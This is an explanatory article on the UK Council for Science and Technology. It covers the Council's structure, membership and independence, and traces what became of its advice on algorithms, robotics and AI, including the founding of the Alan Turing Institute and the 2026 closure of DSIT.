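# The UK Council for Science and Technology and its advice on artificial intelligence

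## What is the Council for Science and Technology, and who sits on it?

The Council for Science and Technology (CST) is a committee of scientists, engineers, business people and investors that advises the UK Prime Minister and Cabinet on science and technology, mainly on questions that cut across government departments. It does not fund research, regulate anyone or make decisions of its own. Its two chairs are the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), an official who holds the seat by virtue of the post, and an independent co-chair from outside government. Members receive expenses but no pay, and spend a day or two a month on the work.

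The Council for Science and Technology has been advising prime ministers on AI for longer than most of the bodies now in the field. It wrote about algorithms in 2013, shortly before the founding of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. It wrote about robotics and AI in 2016, and since 2025 it has advised on AI chip design and AI sovereignty. Under its *Terms of reference*, members meet the Prime Minister at least once a year, which few other groups that comment on AI can count on.

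### From one chair to two

In the 1970s individual departments gained more control over the government's applied research, and nobody at the centre was responsible for setting priorities across them. The Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development (ACARD) took on that task in 1976. The Advisory Council on Science and Technology (ACOST) succeeded it in 1987, with a remit that covered defence as well as civil research. The present Council dates from the 1993 white paper *Realising our potential*, which treated science as a source of economic growth and industry as a partner in funding it. Ministers expected the new Council to advise on the balance of government research.

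The Council gained its two chairs ten years later. During a review of the Council that ended in 2003, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, suggested copying the American practice of an independent co-chair. The reviewers offered a choice between an independent chair and the GCSA. The government chose both, and widened the membership to include economics, health and ethics. It reconstituted the Council again in 2011, with new members and new terms of reference, according to the Council's *Our governance*.

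### How a piece of advice takes shape

The terms of reference outline the procedure, and the Council for Science and Technology's longer guide, *Ways of working*, gives the details.

The Council's topics come from commissions by the Prime Minister or other ministers and from members' suggestions. The co-chairs decide which commissions to accept, and the Council may decline one if it thinks other work would be more valuable. It always answers a request from the Prime Minister, though it can answer that a long study would achieve little. When a member suggests a topic, the Council asks whether the Prime Minister is interested before deciding whether to pursue it. The independent co-chair then coordinates an annual work plan with the GCSA, leaving room for urgent requests. When time is very short, the independent co-chair may act alone on the Council's behalf.

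A subgroup usually carries out each project. The independent co-chair and the secretariat agree on a member to convene it, and it should include both members who know the subject and members with no known position on it. The subgroup can co-opt outside specialists, who do not become Council members and need not go through the public appointments process. For a technical subject like AI, the choice of specialists may matter as much as the Council's membership. Every subgroup disbands when its project ends, so the Council has no permanent AI panel.

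Staff from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which the GCSA heads, provide the secretariat. They gather and analyse evidence and draft conclusions. The Council is also supposed to consult departments while it collects information and as it develops its recommendations.

The subgroup's draft needs approval from the full Council, which meets quarterly. Senior officials from the Treasury and the sponsoring department attend as observers. In March 2026, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *Membership*, the observers were Jessica Glover from the Treasury, Alexandra Jones from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Dave Smith, the National Technology Adviser. Members aim for consensus and should explicitly acknowledge any substantial disagreement. The minutes don't name who made each remark, so outsiders cannot tell who argued for what.

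The Council for Science and Technology often gives its advice in a letter to the Prime Minister. A recent letter, *Achieving stability and growth in the UK chemical sector* (2026), is not about AI but shows the last steps of the process. In the letter, dated 30 July, the co-chairs recommended a minister responsible for critical chemicals and a roadmap for the industry within twelve months. They thanked five people by name for developing the advice and copied the letter to the Chancellor, seven secretaries of state and the Cabinet Secretary, among others. It was published on 25 August.

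The Council normally publishes its advice, but the guide allows two exceptions. The Council can withhold a paper where freedom of information law allows, and it can advise in confidence if the co-chairs agree that this would make the advice more useful. The published letters are therefore only part of what it has told ministers, and outsiders cannot know how large a part.

The government may then reply, and any response is published on the Council's website. Neither the terms of reference nor the guide requires ministers to reply, and there is no deadline. The Council cannot compel an answer, and it awards no funding or contracts that might have given it leverage. By contrast, ministers must by law respond to the Climate Change Committee's annual progress reports. CST has to rely on persuasion and follow-up. Its secretariat keeps subgroup members involved after a letter has been sent, and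 the GCSA chairs the Council's discussions of what became of its advice.

Some of the government bodies connected to the Council have also disappeared. The terms of reference still allow for topics to come from a Science and Technology Cabinet Committee. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reports that a digital and technology committee replaced it, and that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the replacement in September 2026, leaving no Cabinet committee with a specific brief for science or technology. DSIT, the Council's sponsor, had closed in July. The government's fact sheet on that reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office but names no new home for GO-Science or the Council.

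### The members

The Prime Minister appoints most members, for up to two three-year terms. Reappointment depends on satisfactory performance and on the expertise the Council is likely to need next. Four members sit ex officio, because they are the presidents of the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences. The guide also gives an ex officio seat to the chair of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, but the March 2026 membership list shows nobody in that seat.

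Other vacancies go to open competition. The Council for Science and Technology's *Prime Minister seeks a new social and behavioural scientist* gave a closing date of 19 January 2026. Three months later the government announced a new member with that expertise, in *Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (2026). Sharples is a dean at the University of Manchester and was chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport until October 2025.

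That appointment brought the list to 17 members, not counting the two chairs. The Council for Science and Technology's *About us* lists 19 "independent members". That figure is either out of date or includes both chairs, one of whom works for the government.

Most of the Council's AI and computing expertise arrived in early 2025, when eight people joined at once. Government Technology's *New members appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* gave their backgrounds, and three stand out here:

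- Sir Nigel Shadbolt is a professor of computer science at Oxford and co-founded the Open Data Institute, which he chairs.
- Nick McKeown is an emeritus professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Stanford, and was a senior fellow at the chipmaker Intel when he joined.
- Priya Lakhani founded and runs the education technology company CENTURY Tech, and co-founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education.

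Avid Larizadeh Duggan, who joined at the same time, invests in growing companies for a Canadian pension fund. The other four, with their main fields, were Mark Enzer (infrastructure), Dame Lynn Gladden (chemical engineering), Richard Slater (consumer goods research) and Paul Taylor (finance). Going by the posts listed, nobody on the Council works for a company that builds frontier AI models. This avoids one obvious conflict of interest, but it also means the Council lacks first-hand knowledge of that work.

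Conflicts of interest can still arise, and the guide sets out how to handle them. Members enter their interests in a register, which the secretariat updates and republishes before each quarterly meeting. Members should also check the agenda in advance and declare any relevant interests. The co-chairs decide whether a conflict exists, and if the interest belongs to one of them, the other decides. They can send a member out of a discussion, or ask the member to resign if the conflict persists. When a conflict arises in a subgroup, its convenor should tell the full Council which parts of the proposal the member with the conflict helped to draft.

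The guide treats exclusion over a financial interest as rare because the Council hands out no money. This is less reassuring for AI than for most subjects, because advice to back a particular industry, such as chip design, can raise the value of a member's holdings even if the Council awards no contracts.

### The co-chairs

Since the 2003 review, the independent co-chairs have included Sir Keith Peters, Dame Janet Finch, Dame Nancy Rothwell and Lord Browne of Madingley, a former head of BP who now chairs the Francis Crick Institute. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, appointed Browne, according to *New Co-Chair of the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology*, a government announcement. The other co-chair is the GCSA, a job held in turn by Sir David King, Sir John Beddington, Sir Mark Walport, Sir Chris Whitty (as an interim), Sir Patrick Vallance and Dame Angela McLean, who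 took over in April 2023 and is the first woman in the job.

No successor to Browne appears to have been announced as of early December 2026, although one should be known by now on the original timetable. Applications opened on 6 May and closed on 29 June, interviews were due to end by 15 September, and the aim was to finish within three months of the application deadline (Council for Science and Technology, 2026). Rothwell, the former co-chair, sat on the assessment panel. DSIT, the department running the competition, closed partway through the process. Browne was still signing letters at the end of July, and *Burnham advised to create cross-government chemicals taskforce* (Markson, 2026) named both him and McLean as co-chairs on 25 August. There is no sign that McLean has left the GCSA post since.

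### How independent can it be?

The Council relies on GO-Science for its staff, its drafting and much of its information, and an official chairs half its business. Defenders of its independence can point to several safeguards. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of an employer or profession. The independent co-chair leads on the work programme, speaks for the Council in public and takes the chair whenever an item might conflict with the GCSA's role. The GCSA's job is to give independent advice, and the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* describes GO-Science as "semi-autonomous" within its parent department. The close relationship is also useful, because a committee of part-time volunteers needs someone who can get data from departments and get its letters read.

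The chemicals letter, which was meant for publication, is some evidence that the arrangement leaves room to criticise government policy. In it, McLean and Browne told the Prime Minister that the industry suffered from "policy instability, and the absence of a long-term strategy".

However, ministers control who joins. The Prime Minister appoints and reappoints the ordinary members. For the co-chair's post, ministers choose the assessment panel, see the shortlist and make the final choice. The GCSA reports to the Cabinet Secretary and the Prime Minister, and until July 2026 was also on the executive team of DSIT, the department that sponsored the Council. If a member is accused of serious misconduct, the GCSA is one of the people who decide the case.

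The working rules worry me less than the appointments would suggest in one respect and more in another.

They bring officials in early but give them no veto over a finished letter. The GCSA advises members on the "likely government reaction" to their advice, and under the guide, contact should be close enough that there are "no surprises" when the Council reports. Observers can also contribute to the advice. Dave Smith, the National Technology Adviser, appears on the membership list as an observer, and he was one of the five people whom the co-chairs thanked for developing the chemicals advice.

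If the Council is under pressure, it probably comes before a letter is written and affects which subjects the Council takes up and how bluntly it writes. There would be little public evidence of such influence. It is also hard to show that the Council changed policy, because officials may know its recommendations months before the date on the letter, and members may know what officials are already planning.

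### Three tests of influence

Three questions help to distinguish the Council's influence from coincidence: whether its advice came before the government's decision, whether the government cited the Council when it acted, and who else was asking for the same thing. The timing of a letter is weak evidence on its own, because officials and members share so much beforehand.

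## What came of its letters on algorithms in 2013 and on robotics and AI in 2016?

By those tests, the Council's 2013 letter on algorithms is probably its biggest success in this field. Its 2016 letter on robotics and AI is much harder to credit with any results. Sir Mark Walport, then the GCSA, and Dame Nancy Rothwell, then the independent co-chair, signed both.

### The Age of Algorithms

The Council for Science and Technology's *The Age of Algorithms* is a five-page letter to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, dated 7 June 2013, and is mainly about the supply of skilled people. Walport and Rothwell expected the amount of available data to grow more than tenfold in five years, mostly as speech, text, email and video that doesn't fit neatly into a database. They believed there was a shortage of the scientists, mathematicians, engineers and technicians who write the algorithms that make such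 data useful. They argued that algorithms cross borders easily but most of the economic benefit goes to whoever develops them, and that other countries would compete for the same workers.

The Council wrote to the Prime Minister about algorithms in 2013 because no single department or industry covered the subject. Better algorithms would affect shops, hospitals and car insurance, and would raise questions about privacy and citizens' rights. The letter does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence", and it mentions machine learning once, as a possible part of a postgraduate course.

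The letter has six numbered recommendations:

1. Schools should recruit teachers trained in computer science and keep their training up to date, and the Department for Education should make sure that good courses exist for them.
2. The Department for Education should include logic, algorithms and statistics in mathematics courses after the age of 16.
3. The government should sponsor a new Computer Literacy Campaign, in the spirit of the BBC's campaign of the 1980s.
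4. Computer science departments should build practical data science courses with other departments and with companies, and universities should develop master's and doctoral programmes.
5. The government should check in about three years how universities and business had responded, and consider whether to step in.
6. The government, universities and industry should create a national centre for algorithms and data science, perhaps called the Alan Turing Centre.

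Britain already had the Open Data Institute and the Connected Digital Economy Catapult, which helped start-ups, and the Hartree Centre, which put supercomputers to practical use. The Council thought research on algorithms still lacked a place where universities, companies and public bodies could work together. It wanted a new centre to do research with practical uses, attract leading figures from abroad, train senior managers in the use of data, and pass on skills and technology. The centre would also give policymakers technically informed advice on the wider implications of algorithms.

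### From the letter to the Alan Turing Institute

The government took up the sixth recommendation just over nine months later. Walport's office, GO-Science, drew up a plan and a budget bid and discussed the plan with academics and business leaders, according to *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026), an official case study. On 19 March 2014 the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced £42 million over five years for an Alan Turing Institute.

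The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, then coordinated the project. It chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick as founding partners, which were also to contribute funding, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge announced as one of five key partners*. The institute opened in 2015. It added AI to its remit in 2017 after a government recommendation, according to the University of Manchester's *The Alan Turing Institute*.

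The order of events supports crediting the Council. Its letter preceded the Budget by more than nine months, and the government adopted an unusually specific proposal, including the name. Turing's posthumous pardon came in December 2013, six months after the Council had suggested naming the centre after him. The name is weaker evidence of the Council's influence than it looks, though, because the campaign to clear him was already long-running and well known.

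The original announcement, *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014), does not mention the Council. It justifies the spending with outside estimates, including one that big data could be worth £216 billion to the economy. The government's web page for the letter links to that announcement, but the Council did not receive full credit until the January 2026 case study by the government's own science office. As the Council's secretariat and the author of the budget bid, that office was also praising its own work. The case study attributes 12 recommendations to the letter, which has six. The error may come from adding the six functions listed for the centre.

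Some public money for data science was likely with or without the Council. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay on Alec Muffett's blog, points out that the government had named big data one of its "Eight Great Technologies" in 2013. The Council's own letter notes that ministers had made the information economy a priority sector and were already preparing a strategy for it. The Council's contribution was probably the form that the money took, a single national centre.

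Even that contribution is hard to separate from Walport's, because he co-signed the advice and then ran the office that turned it into a bid. The same letter from a committee of outsiders with no such person in government might have had no effect.

### The other five recommendations

The official case study follows only the sixth recommendation, and the evidence on the rest is patchy. On schools, the Council's advice partly matched existing plans, since a new computing curriculum was already due to take effect in 2014. The Council wanted a change in teacher training, which a new curriculum does not provide by itself.

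The 2014 Budget that funded the Turing Institute also included £106 million for new Centres for Doctoral Training (Royal Society, 2014), which train PhD students in groups. The Royal Society did not say how many of the places were for data science, so the funding at best partly matches the council's advice on postgraduate courses.

The three-year check on universities and business would have fallen due in mid-2016. That October the Council asked the government to investigate the supply of advanced skills in robotics and AI, which suggests that it did not consider the wider question settled. Timing alone would be weak evidence that the Council caused any later changes in post-16 mathematics or the literacy campaign, because many people were arguing for better computing education. The Council itself cited the Royal Society's 2012 report on the subject and a study for the innovation charity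 Nesta that had made the same point about a campaign.

### How the institute has fared

A government can follow advice and still get a disappointing result, so the Turing Institute's later record is relevant here. The Council's letter called for a public-private partnership but otherwise left others to decide who would run the centre, what its budget would be and how to measure its success.

The essay on Muffett's blog blames the decision to build the institute around universities. Academics kept their main jobs elsewhere and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. The founding universities both paid into the institute and received grants from it. In 2019, by the essay's figures, the five founders put in £5 million and got back £9.8 million, while newer partners put in £8 million and got back less than £4 million. The essay also says that the institute's published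 work did not mention language models until early 2023. The account is hostile and relies heavily on unnamed insiders, but official reviewers had already raised the same concern about governance.

EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), conducted by an independent panel, was more favourable. The panel's chair, Nick Jennings, was one of the four outside specialists whom the Council had thanked for help with the 2013 letter. The panel found high-quality research and "clear value" in the institute's work, but also found that its governance was a barrier to acting as a national institute, that some researchers felt shut out, and that its financial oversight could not show how all the public money was spent. Some people told the panel that a single university could have run the same programmes, though others disagreed. The panel backed further core funding of at least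 £15 million a year on condition that the institute had new governance, a clearer strategy, a business plan and a five-year financial plan.

The institute received a £100 million settlement in 2024. In July 2025, however, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it by letter to close most of its research programmes and refocus on defence and national security, according to UnHerd (2025). Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding. The institute agreed in August to "step up" its defence and national security work, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported. A staff complaint to the charity regulator accused the leadership of misusing public funds and creating a toxic workplace. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her departure in September, saying that it was the right time for new leadership.

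Lord Vallance, by then a minister, had co-chaired the Council as Government Chief Scientific Adviser. He told Parliament the same month that the institute still needed to move from a broad portfolio to "a more focused model" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

This narrowing took the institute away from part of what the Council had proposed. The institute's leaders allegedly told staff that ministers had no interest in work on digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. In 2013 the Council had wanted the centre to advise policymakers on these subjects.

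In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of EPSRC, published the results of another independent review. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports strong science but describes strategic alignment and value for money as "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission, built around national resilience, security and defence, and to bring back outside scientific scrutiny. UKRI asked for a plan by September.

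More recently, on 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". In October the institute also advertised for a senior scientist in "sovereign language modelling", an area that critics had accused it of missing. The Council can fairly claim to have started a lasting institution. But it is doubtful that the country got what the Council had in mind, and much of the fault lies in decisions that the letter left open.

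### The financial technology sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision. The advice that led to Britain's sandbox for financial technology came from the GCSA, not the Council, though Walport's two roles make them easy to confuse. Osborne commissioned the work in 2014, and Walport's report, *FinTech Futures*, appeared in March 2015. Its eighth recommendation, modelled on clinical trials, was that companies pilot products under an agreed protocol, with provisional licences and close oversight. In that month's Budget, Osborne asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to develop the idea. The FCA received 146 applications in the first year and took 41 to the testing phase, according to *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), another official case study, which credits the GCSA and does not mention the Council. The FCA already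 had a related programme, Project Innovate, which aimed to remove regulatory obstacles to new products and which Walport's report praised. The sandbox work has since grown to include a "Supercharged Sandbox" within the FCA's AI Lab, as the FCA's *Innovation Insights* describes.

### Robotics, automation and AI

The Council returned to computing on 21 October 2016, when Walport and Rothwell (2016) sent the new Prime Minister, Theresa May, a letter titled *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence (RAAI)*. They admitted that Britain had missed its chance to play a significant role in designing or using industrial robots, but thought it could do better in the next wave because machines were becoming able to work in unfamiliar places and cope with unexpected events. They expected this change to open up markets outside factories and to make software and AI more important, and they considered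 Britain a world leader in both fields.

The economic case relied on an estimate that these technologies would have an effect of up to $4.5 trillion a year on global markets by 2025. It also drew on a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, which found that robots had added about as much to annual productivity growth as steam had in nineteenth-century Britain. China, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States were already investing, while British companies often didn't know what returns to expect and had nowhere to try the equipment.

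The most distinctive of Walport and Rothwell's three recommendations was a programme of challenges modelled on those of DARPA, the American defence research agency, but with a more civilian purpose. The government would define a hard problem, set a demanding timetable, open the contest to small companies as well as large ones, and accept that some attempts would fail. Public bodies could then buy the results. The Council suggested exploring health and social care, including robotic surgery and help with independent living, and hazardous environments, such as nuclear sites and underwater oil and gas equipment.

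They also wanted more demonstration facilities, where companies could test robots, rent space and get engineering advice. Finally, they proposed expanding EPSRC's doctoral training, whose centres had up to ten applicants for each place. Many companies had complained of a shortage of systems engineers, but the Council said it could not corroborate this and asked the government to investigate.

Philip Bond of the University of Bristol led the work with four colleagues, including Steven Cowley, who ran the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Colin Smith, a group president at Rolls-Royce. Cowley and Smith knew industry's needs first-hand, but their organisations might also benefit from public money for robots in dangerous places. The letter gives their posts but does not discuss their interests.

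The treatment of jobs is the weakest part of the argument. Walport and Rothwell were "struck by the lack of robust evidence" on the social and economic effects of these technologies, including job losses. They urged the government to commission research and help displaced workers retrain, but warned that policy could not wait for definitive findings. That advice is reasonable, but they also asserted that Britain would protect and create jobs in the long run only by investing in the field, a confident claim given how weak they had just said the evidence was. They said little about other risks and did not repeat the privacy concerns raised in 2013.

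### The reply, and what followed

May answered on 30 November, two days after the government published the letter. In a short reply (10 Downing Street, 2016), she welcomed the report, mentioned healthcare and hazardous environments, and described existing efforts on digital skills. She did not take up the challenge programme or the demonstration facilities, and committed no money. She promised a fuller response "in due course". None appears on the government's page for the correspondence, the Council for Science and Technology's *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence* (2016), which has not changed since officials added her reply on 19 December 2016.

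The government later launched programmes that closely resembled the advice. May announced the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund on 21 November 2016, a month after the Council wrote, and the government said it had modelled the fund on DARPA. In 2017 ministers gave £93 million from the fund to robotics and AI for extreme environments, including nuclear sites and offshore energy, which was close to one of the two areas the Council had suggested. The AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement between government and industry, included more doctoral places, as the Council had wanted.

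The timing is consistent with the letter having had an influence, but it is weaker evidence than in 2013. A month is very little time to design a large national fund, so officials had probably begun before the letter arrived. They may have heard the Council's ideas in draft, or Council members may have heard about the officials' plans. The Sector Deal has a more obvious source in the 2017 review that Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti carried out for the government, which also called for more PhD places in AI.

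Walport and Rothwell acknowledged that others had asked for much of this first. They noted that the 2014 national strategy for robotics and autonomous systems had made "a similar recommendation" on challenge areas, and presented their proposals as a way to build on it. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had published a report on robotics and AI on 12 October, nine days before the Council wrote. In her reply, May credited the committee with making the case for a government strategy and thanked the Council mainly for highlighting the field's importance.

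The Council's letter may still have strengthened the case for including robotics, since it came from the GCSA's own committee and was copied to the Chancellor and the business secretary in the weeks before the fund's launch. The choice of hazardous environments is the best evidence for this, because it is more specific than a general call to invest. But nuclear and offshore companies had their own reasons to want such machines, and the fund might well have supported them without the letter.

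## Where did the Council stand as other bodies took on AI?

The Council for Science and Technology does not appear to have published a letter devoted to AI between October 2016, when it wrote about robotics, and its work on chip design in 2025. Members agreed to advise on chips in June 2025, according to the Council's *Meeting summary, June 2025* (2025), so the gap lasted almost nine years. In that time, ChatGPT was released, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and ministers set up several new sources of AI advice.

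### What the Council discussed in the meantime

Members kept up with AI but wrote little about it. In April 2017 they reviewed the impact of the robotics letter and met the leaders of the Alan Turing Institute (Council for Science and Technology, 2017). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came to the next meeting, but to discuss the work of the National Infrastructure Commission, of which he was a member. In March 2018 the Council discussed a letter on computational modelling, and officials told members about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government adviser on data and AI (Council for Science and Technology, 2018).

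The Council came closest to AI policy that September, in *Reforming the governance of technological innovation* (2018). Sir Patrick Vallance, the new GCSA, and Dame Nancy Rothwell feared that regulators would notice new technologies late or discourage useful products by accident. They made four recommendations:

- The Better Regulation Executive, the government unit for regulatory policy, should look out for new technologies and warn regulators about them. The suggested priorities included "the use of data and AI in medicine".
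- Ministers should consider guidance, codes of practice and standards alongside formal rules, and plan to revise the rules as technology changes.
- Companies should have a single place to take regulatory questions.
- Government should evaluate experiments such as regulatory sandboxes and set up a network through which regulators could share what worked.

Vallance and Rothwell suggested exploring the ethics of machine autonomy, but their main concern was making Britain attractive to investors. In June 2019 ministers announced a Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee with a task similar to the one in their first recommendation. The timing suggests that the advice may have influenced ministers, but they already had a working group on future regulation when Vallance and Rothwell wrote, and they chose an independent committee rather than a function inside the existing unit.

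AI then became less prominent in the Council's programme. Its projects in March 2019 covered research spending, the spread of technology through the economy, financial stability and technology for learning (Council for Science and Technology, 2019).

The Council returned to AI in 2023. According to the Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, told members in June about the AI safety summit he was planning, and they advised his Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, on growth opportunities from AI. In September they advised officials on the energy implications of very large data centres. In December two professors, Mark Parsons and Zoubin Ghahramani, spoke to them about Britain's computing needs. Ghahramani had led a government review of the subject. According to the Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary, December 2023* (2024), the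 discussion covered a long-term plan for computing and the supply of skilled people, from chip design to running data centres. Chip design was the subject of a full report two years later.

None of this seems to have led the Council to write a letter at the time. The two reports it was finishing in September 2023 were about space and the creative industries (Council for Science and Technology, 2023). It may have advised on AI in confidence, as its rules allow, but a minister who wanted help with AI that year would have found little in its published advice.

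### The joint statement with PCAST

On 14 March 2024 the Council met its American counterpart, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), in Washington. The two issued a *Joint Statement to Leaders* (2024), addressed to Sunak and President Joe Biden, which contains the Council's most direct published comments on AI in this period.

The section on AI is short and cautious. The two councils welcomed what each government was doing at home and encouraged international cooperation, including under the Bletchley Declaration agreed at the 2023 summit. They noted that private money was driving most AI development and called for "careful consideration" of how much public money should go into AI research, and where. They also supported safe access to accurate, representative data, and closer coordination of research between the two countries.

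Elsewhere in the statement, the councils made recommendations, such as that the two governments work together to understand geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). On AI, they offered only encouragement and support. That section seems unlikely to have changed any decision by either leader.

According to the Council for Science and Technology's *Joint meeting summary, March 2024* (2024), members discussed Biden's executive order on AI, the energy efficiency of AI computing, the management of public data and the most promising uses of the technology. The American side included Lisa Su, who ran the chipmaker AMD, Bill Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, while the British council had nobody in a comparable position.

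PCAST also went further on its own. Its *2024 meetings* (2024) shows that on 23 April the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene presented a full report on using AI in research for PCAST to consider. The Council for Science and Technology agreed in June that joint meetings should become routine, but its *Meeting summary, June 2024* (2024) records no AI project of the Council's own. By March 2025 the Council was advising on the National Data Library, a government plan to make public data easier to use, which is relevant to AI but not mainly about it.

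### Did the Council create the National Science and Technology Council?

During the gap the Council put more effort into how government manages science as a whole. Its main advice on this was *The UK as a science and technology superpower* (2021), a letter to Boris Johnson dated 14 June 2021. Vallance and Lord Browne, the co-chairs, wanted total investment in science and technology to rise by at least half, and the share coming from business to rise from 55% to 75%. An attached report has nine numbered recommendations, although the government's web page for the letter counts ten:

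1. Spend on a scale that matches the ambition, by bringing forward the target of 2.4% of GDP for research and development and planning for 3%.
2. Put more public money into the late stages of development, without cutting early research.
3. Coordinate science and innovation through a central cabinet committee.
4. Get better at choosing which fields to back, and align departments behind the choices.
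5. Fund development as an investor would, with faster decisions and some tolerance of failure.
6. Support clusters of research and innovation around the country.
7. Give someone clear responsibility for skills in strategically important fields.
8. Build lasting research partnerships with other countries, including new funding for work with allies on security.
9. Lead international debate on the ethics and standards of new technology.

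None of the nine is specifically about AI, but the fourth is relevant to it. Under that heading, Vallance and Browne endorsed a framework from the government's 2021 review of foreign and security policy. The framework sorted technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with partners, and those it only needs secure access to. The Council later faced the same choice over AI when it considered sovereignty.

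On 21 June, a week after the date on the letter, Johnson announced a National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which he would chair. He also announced that Vallance would become National Technology Adviser and head a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Prime Minister’s plans to make the UK a global science superpower* (2021).

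The Council's third recommendation backed a plan already under discussion, although the dates alone suggest a quick success for the Council. Vallance and Browne wrote that they "welcome the proposal" for a science and technology cabinet committee, and offered principles to guide its decisions. They did not ask for a new strategy office. Sir Paul Nurse had already called for a ministerial committee in his 2015 review of the research councils.

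The Council may have influenced the plan earlier. The business secretary and the digital secretary attended its March 2021 meeting, and Vallance could speak to the Prime Minister when he needed to. In the Civil Service's *UK's quest to be a global science superpower* (2022), Vallance wrote that he had been helping Johnson to set up both new structures. Because he co-wrote the advice, helped to build the new system and was the first head of part of it, the Council's influence can't be separated from his. Johnson met members on 1 July and replied in writing on 23 September, both too late to have affected the June announcement. The evidence shows at most that the Council endorsed the NSTC and perhaps helped to shape it.

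The two councils have confusingly similar names but do different jobs. The NSTC was a cabinet committee of ministers, who could settle disputes between departments and commit the government to a decision. Vallance described its purpose as making strategic decisions. Browne, in *Harnessing the power of science, engineering and technology* (2022), described the Council for Science and Technology as a group of leading experts who give independent advice. These experts cannot change policy as ministers can, but they can tell a Prime Minister that a policy is failing and, if necessary, say so in public, which ministers seldom do.

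The NSTC began slowly. By late January 2022 it had met once and chosen four initial goals, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Meeting of FTSE 100 Companies with Andrew McCosh* (2022). The defence think tank RUSI had already warned in *The UK as a ‘Global Science Superpower’* that the new structures risked "promising plenty but delivering little". Cabinet committees also last only as long as a Prime Minister wants them. Andy Burnham has since abolished the digital and technology committee that replaced the one for science and technology, so the Council has outlasted the ministerial committees it asked for.

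### Who advised on AI instead

For much of the gap, the government had a committee specifically for AI, the AI Council. It grew out of the 2017 review by Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti and began work in 2019, chaired by the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. Its independent members advised ministers and promoted the use of AI in business and society.

In January 2021 the AI Council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations on research, skills, data, public trust and the adoption of AI, and called for a national AI strategy. Members then held round tables to inform the strategy (AI Council, 2021), which ministers published that September. When the AI Council closed, the UK government's *AI Council* announcement credited it with a key role in both the strategy and the 2023 white paper on AI regulation. None of the Council for Science and Technology's own advice on AI in those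 years has as strong a record of being followed by policy and credited by government.

The two bodies had people in common. Chris Bishop of Microsoft sat on both. Sir Mark Walport, who had signed the 2013 and 2016 letters, was at the AI Council's meeting in April 2023, as was Dame Ottoline Leyser, who attended both councils as head of UKRI. This overlap may help to explain the gap, since a general committee with a few days a month to spend had little reason to duplicate the work of a specialist one that shared some of its members.

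That explanation holds only until the middle of 2023. The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June, and the government invited its members to become individual advisers to DSIT, the department Sunak had created in February to bring science and technology policy together. This left Britain without a standing committee of outside experts on AI while public interest in AI was surging. The Council for Science and Technology could have filled the gap but did not do so for two years.

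Individuals, including Vallance, and new government teams filled the gap. In March 2023, shortly before he left the GCSA post, Vallance published a review of digital regulation that Hunt had commissioned. He recommended an AI sandbox run jointly by several regulators and a clear government position on how copyright applies to generative AI. Ministers accepted his recommendations, but an attempt to get technology companies and rights holders to agree on a copyright code failed the following year. Like Walport's financial technology report, the review came from the GCSA and not from the Council. Walport had once defended such arrangements to a House of Commons committee, saying that having "many conduits for science advice" was a strength.

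Sunak chose Matt Clifford, a technology investor, as his representative for the summit. Dame Angela McLean, by then the GCSA, attended. The government also set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its technical staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, often with access that the companies do not give the public. The Council's members are volunteers who meet quarterly, so they cannot do such work, however much they know about computing.

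The institute has also advised Downing Street directly through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while keeping her institute job. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and her brief included preparing for the effects of "transformative AI".

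### The July 2026 reorganisation

Burnham closed DSIT on 21 July 2026 and divided its work among three departments. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. An enlarged culture department took the Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety. The third was a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The newsletter article *DSIT is abolished* (Digital Sovereignty Brief, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said where data policy would go, six days after DSIT had opened a consultation on the sovereignty of British data.

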